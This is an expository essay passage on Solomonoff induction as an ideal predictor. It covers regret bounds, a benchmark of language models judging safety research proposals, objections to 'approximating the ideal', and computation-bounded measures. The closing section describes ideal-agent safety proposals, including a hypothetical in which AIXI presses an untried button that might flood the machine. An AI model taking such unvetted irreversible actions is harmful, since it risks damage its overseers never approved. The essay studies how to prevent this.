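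It is harder to show that the ideal would repeat a mistake than to argue that it would avoid it. One can argue that it would avoid the mistake by pointing to a program that does so and has a lower total than the faulty rule. Showing that it would repeat the mistake requires ruling out every better program that nobody has thought of, so a developer who blames the data may not have found the right algorithm yet.

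### What real scores reveal about the ideal

The regret bound lets us use any real predictor's loss to set an upper limit on the ideal's loss. But no measurement can show how much better the ideal would do, because no program can determine when its estimate of the ideal's loss has converged.

Judging research plans is a good example because nobody knows the best possible score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher preferred. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs for which one researcher was very confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60%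 of the time, and the other models' results were within the range of chance.

An ideal predictor could exceed the researchers' 77%. For many pairs, that estimate compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second, which adds noise. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. An ideal predictor could also learn each researcher's tastes, and might then predict a preference better than a colleague with different tastes would.

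The 77% is a weaker lower limit on the ideal than it looks, because the regret bound covers log loss, not the share of correct choices. A forecaster who is right 77% of the time and always states a confidence of 77% has a log loss of about 0.78 bits per pair, compared with one bit for a coin toss. Over 92 pairs, the difference adds up to about 20 bits. A program that reproduces the researchers' judgement would surely take more than 20 bits to describe, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the ideal would beat a coin toss on this test. If the program took 1,000 bits, the bound would guarantee this only after about 4,500 pairs.

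Is the gap between 60% and 77% due to missing information or to a poor algorithm? The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field, and some of what they had learned may not be in any training data. But missing information can't explain everything. Fable 5 got 48% right when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, with the same knowledge in both cases. (Each figure has a margin of about ten points, so chance may account for part of the rise.)

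Other errors are easier to diagnose. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A short program could query a model with both orders and average the two probabilities, and its log loss would never be higher than the model's average loss over the two orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, or about three pairs. Under the ideal's own probabilities, removing information would never improve its expected score. Better algorithms could therefore fix at least some of these mistakes, and showing this does not require knowing how well the ideal would score.

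### Is "approximate the ideal" useful advice?

Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that algorithmic probability could be "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg compares this idea with ideal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies the rules a perfect reasoner would follow, which real people can only approximate. The usual way to approximate $M$ is to limit the length and running time of the programs, then raise the limits as more computation becomes available.

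Sterkenburg's first objection is that every computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some universal machine. Even a rule that always predicts the opposite of today's weather for tomorrow counts, if the machine runs that rule first and the limits are too low for it to run anything else. Calling a language model such an approximation therefore doesn't imply that it predicts well.

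The second objection is that the theory doesn't rank approximations. Suppose one method runs all programs of up to 20 bits for a trillion steps each, and another runs all programs of up to 40 bits for a thousand steps. Both approach $M$ as the length and step limits rise. The first will do better on data from a short, slow program and the second on data from a longer, faster one. More computation can even make predictions worse for a while, as in the earlier example with 010101.

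By Putnam's argument, a predictor with $k$ bits of code fails on some pattern whose program is only slightly longer than $k$ bits. A predictor that learns every pattern with a program of up to $n$ bits must therefore have nearly $n$ bits of code. Code length is only a rough guide to a predictor's quality, though, because a long program can also predict badly. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

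The information vantage point resolves the first objection, because the backwards weather rule has no special status once people have agreed on a machine and a tape. It also lets us compare methods with the ideal on actual data. Suppose a program that anyone can download loses 5,000 bits on some dataset, and its address takes 100 bits. Ignoring the constants, the ideal loses at most 5,100 bits, so a method that loses 5,200 is at least 100 bits worse than the ideal.

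This doesn't rank methods on data that nobody has seen yet. Two methods may have the same loss on every past case and disagree about the next one. Statisticians could also compare the three programs without mentioning $M$. The ideal adds the theorem that nobody can do much better than $M^q$ with the information on the tape, and this theorem is about a predictor that nobody can run. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend aiming for that predictor's regret bound at least against rivals that use far less computation than the system has available, which is sensible but much narrower advice than "approximate Solomonoff induction".

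The ideal has had little influence so far on how AI systems are built. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, called the practical methods derived from it "a mere shadow" of the theory. *From AGI to ASI* grants that the theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI, and compares it to thermodynamics, which doesn't contain the recipe for a combustion engine. That comparison is somewhat too favorable, because an engineer can calculate a heat engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures, whereas nobody can calculate the ideal predictor's loss.

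### Yardsticks that count computation

Comparing a predictor to the ideal also doesn't measure how much computation it saves. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the Transformer. An ideal predictor with only the information available in 1960 would lack facts that nobody could have computed, such as later political events and data from new telescopes, but it would gain almost nothing from the decades of research on algorithms since then.

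An uncomputable benchmark can make the diagnosis of errors misleading. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string that looks like coin flips. If the generator's code takes 1,000 bits and the key 128, the ideal predictor loses at most about 1,128 bits on a million bits of output. A real predictor that can't break the generator loses about a million. By the water-bird test, the algorithm is at fault, even though possibly no feasible algorithm could do better.

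Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between data and computing time to other work. One example is *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), in which Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit $T$. From this set $\mathcal{P}_T$ they choose the program that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \big\{\, |P| + \mathbf{E}[-\log_2 P(X)] \,\big\}.$$

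The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with limited time can learn from them. The remaining log loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such an observer. For the pseudorandom string, the best feasible program gives each bit a probability of one half, so the epiplexity is tiny and the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. This matches what a real learner would experience. Finding $P^*$ exactly would still require searching an enormous number of programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks.

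*Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Nakkiran, 2021) compares learning methods by how fast their error falls as the number of examples $n$ grows. It shows that a single learner can achieve the best possible rate among all methods with a given running time, such as one proportional to $n^2$, while needing only slightly more time itself. The learner tries more programs as the data grow and keeps whichever works best. Unlike $M$, it is computable, but it isn't practical. If it tried only $\log_2 n$ programs, for example, it would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples to try every program of up to 20 bits.

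One can also limit the computing power of the world that produces the data. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych and colleagues, 2026) studies no-regret learning in such a world. "No regret" usually means that the learner's average extra loss compared with the best rival shrinks to zero. The restriction seems natural because Putnam's adversary has to run the predictor to defeat it, and a world with less computing power than the predictor can't do that.

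All these benchmarks are closer to practice than $M$, but they depend on a time limit that somebody has to choose. A string that appears random when analysed on a laptop can turn out to have a simple structure when analysed with a data centre's computing power. Depending on a time limit is appropriate when judging whether a system uses its computation well, but the ideal without a time limit is still the better guide to whether the data contain the answer at all.

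### Safety results for ideal agents

Some researchers use ideal agents to study safety instead of accuracy. In *Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter define an agent that takes the most probable environments until their weights add up to more than a chosen level. It then judges each plan by its worst result in any of them, rather than by an average over all environments. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe.

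Suppose button A on the coffee machine always gives a reward of 0.3, and nobody has tried button C. Programs with 99% of the weight predict that C gives a reward of 1 every time. A program with the remaining 1% predicts that C floods the machine and ends all reward. AIXI expects 0.99 per step from C and presses it. The pessimistic agent, with a level of 99.5%, includes the flood among its possible environments, so it presses A or asks the mentor. If the mentor presses C and gets coffee, that rules out the flood program, and the agent can use C from then on.

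Cohen and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about its hypotheses, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a kind of event that hasn't happened before. The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and it asks for help less and less often. Ebtekar and colleagues cite *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) as another proposal that relies on an ideal agent's uncertainty.

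The reason for caution also applies to real systems. If the training data fit both a safe rule and one that is safe only under the training conditions, even unlimited computation leaves some doubt, and a smaller model has no better grounds for confidence. The smaller model could still be more confident than the ideal and happen to be right. The regret bound doesn't rule this out in a single case, because a model that is 99% sure of an event where the ideal is 80% sure gains only 0.3 bits if the event occurs. But nobody should rely on such confidence before taking an irreversible action.

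The guarantees are harder to apply to real systems, because they depend on weights that such systems can only estimate. If a neural network gave the flood a weight of 0.1% instead of 1%, the other programs would exceed the 99.5% level by themselves, so the agent would leave the flood out and press C. An error this small would hardly show up in the network's average accuracy, so developers would have to test its estimates of rare dangers separately.
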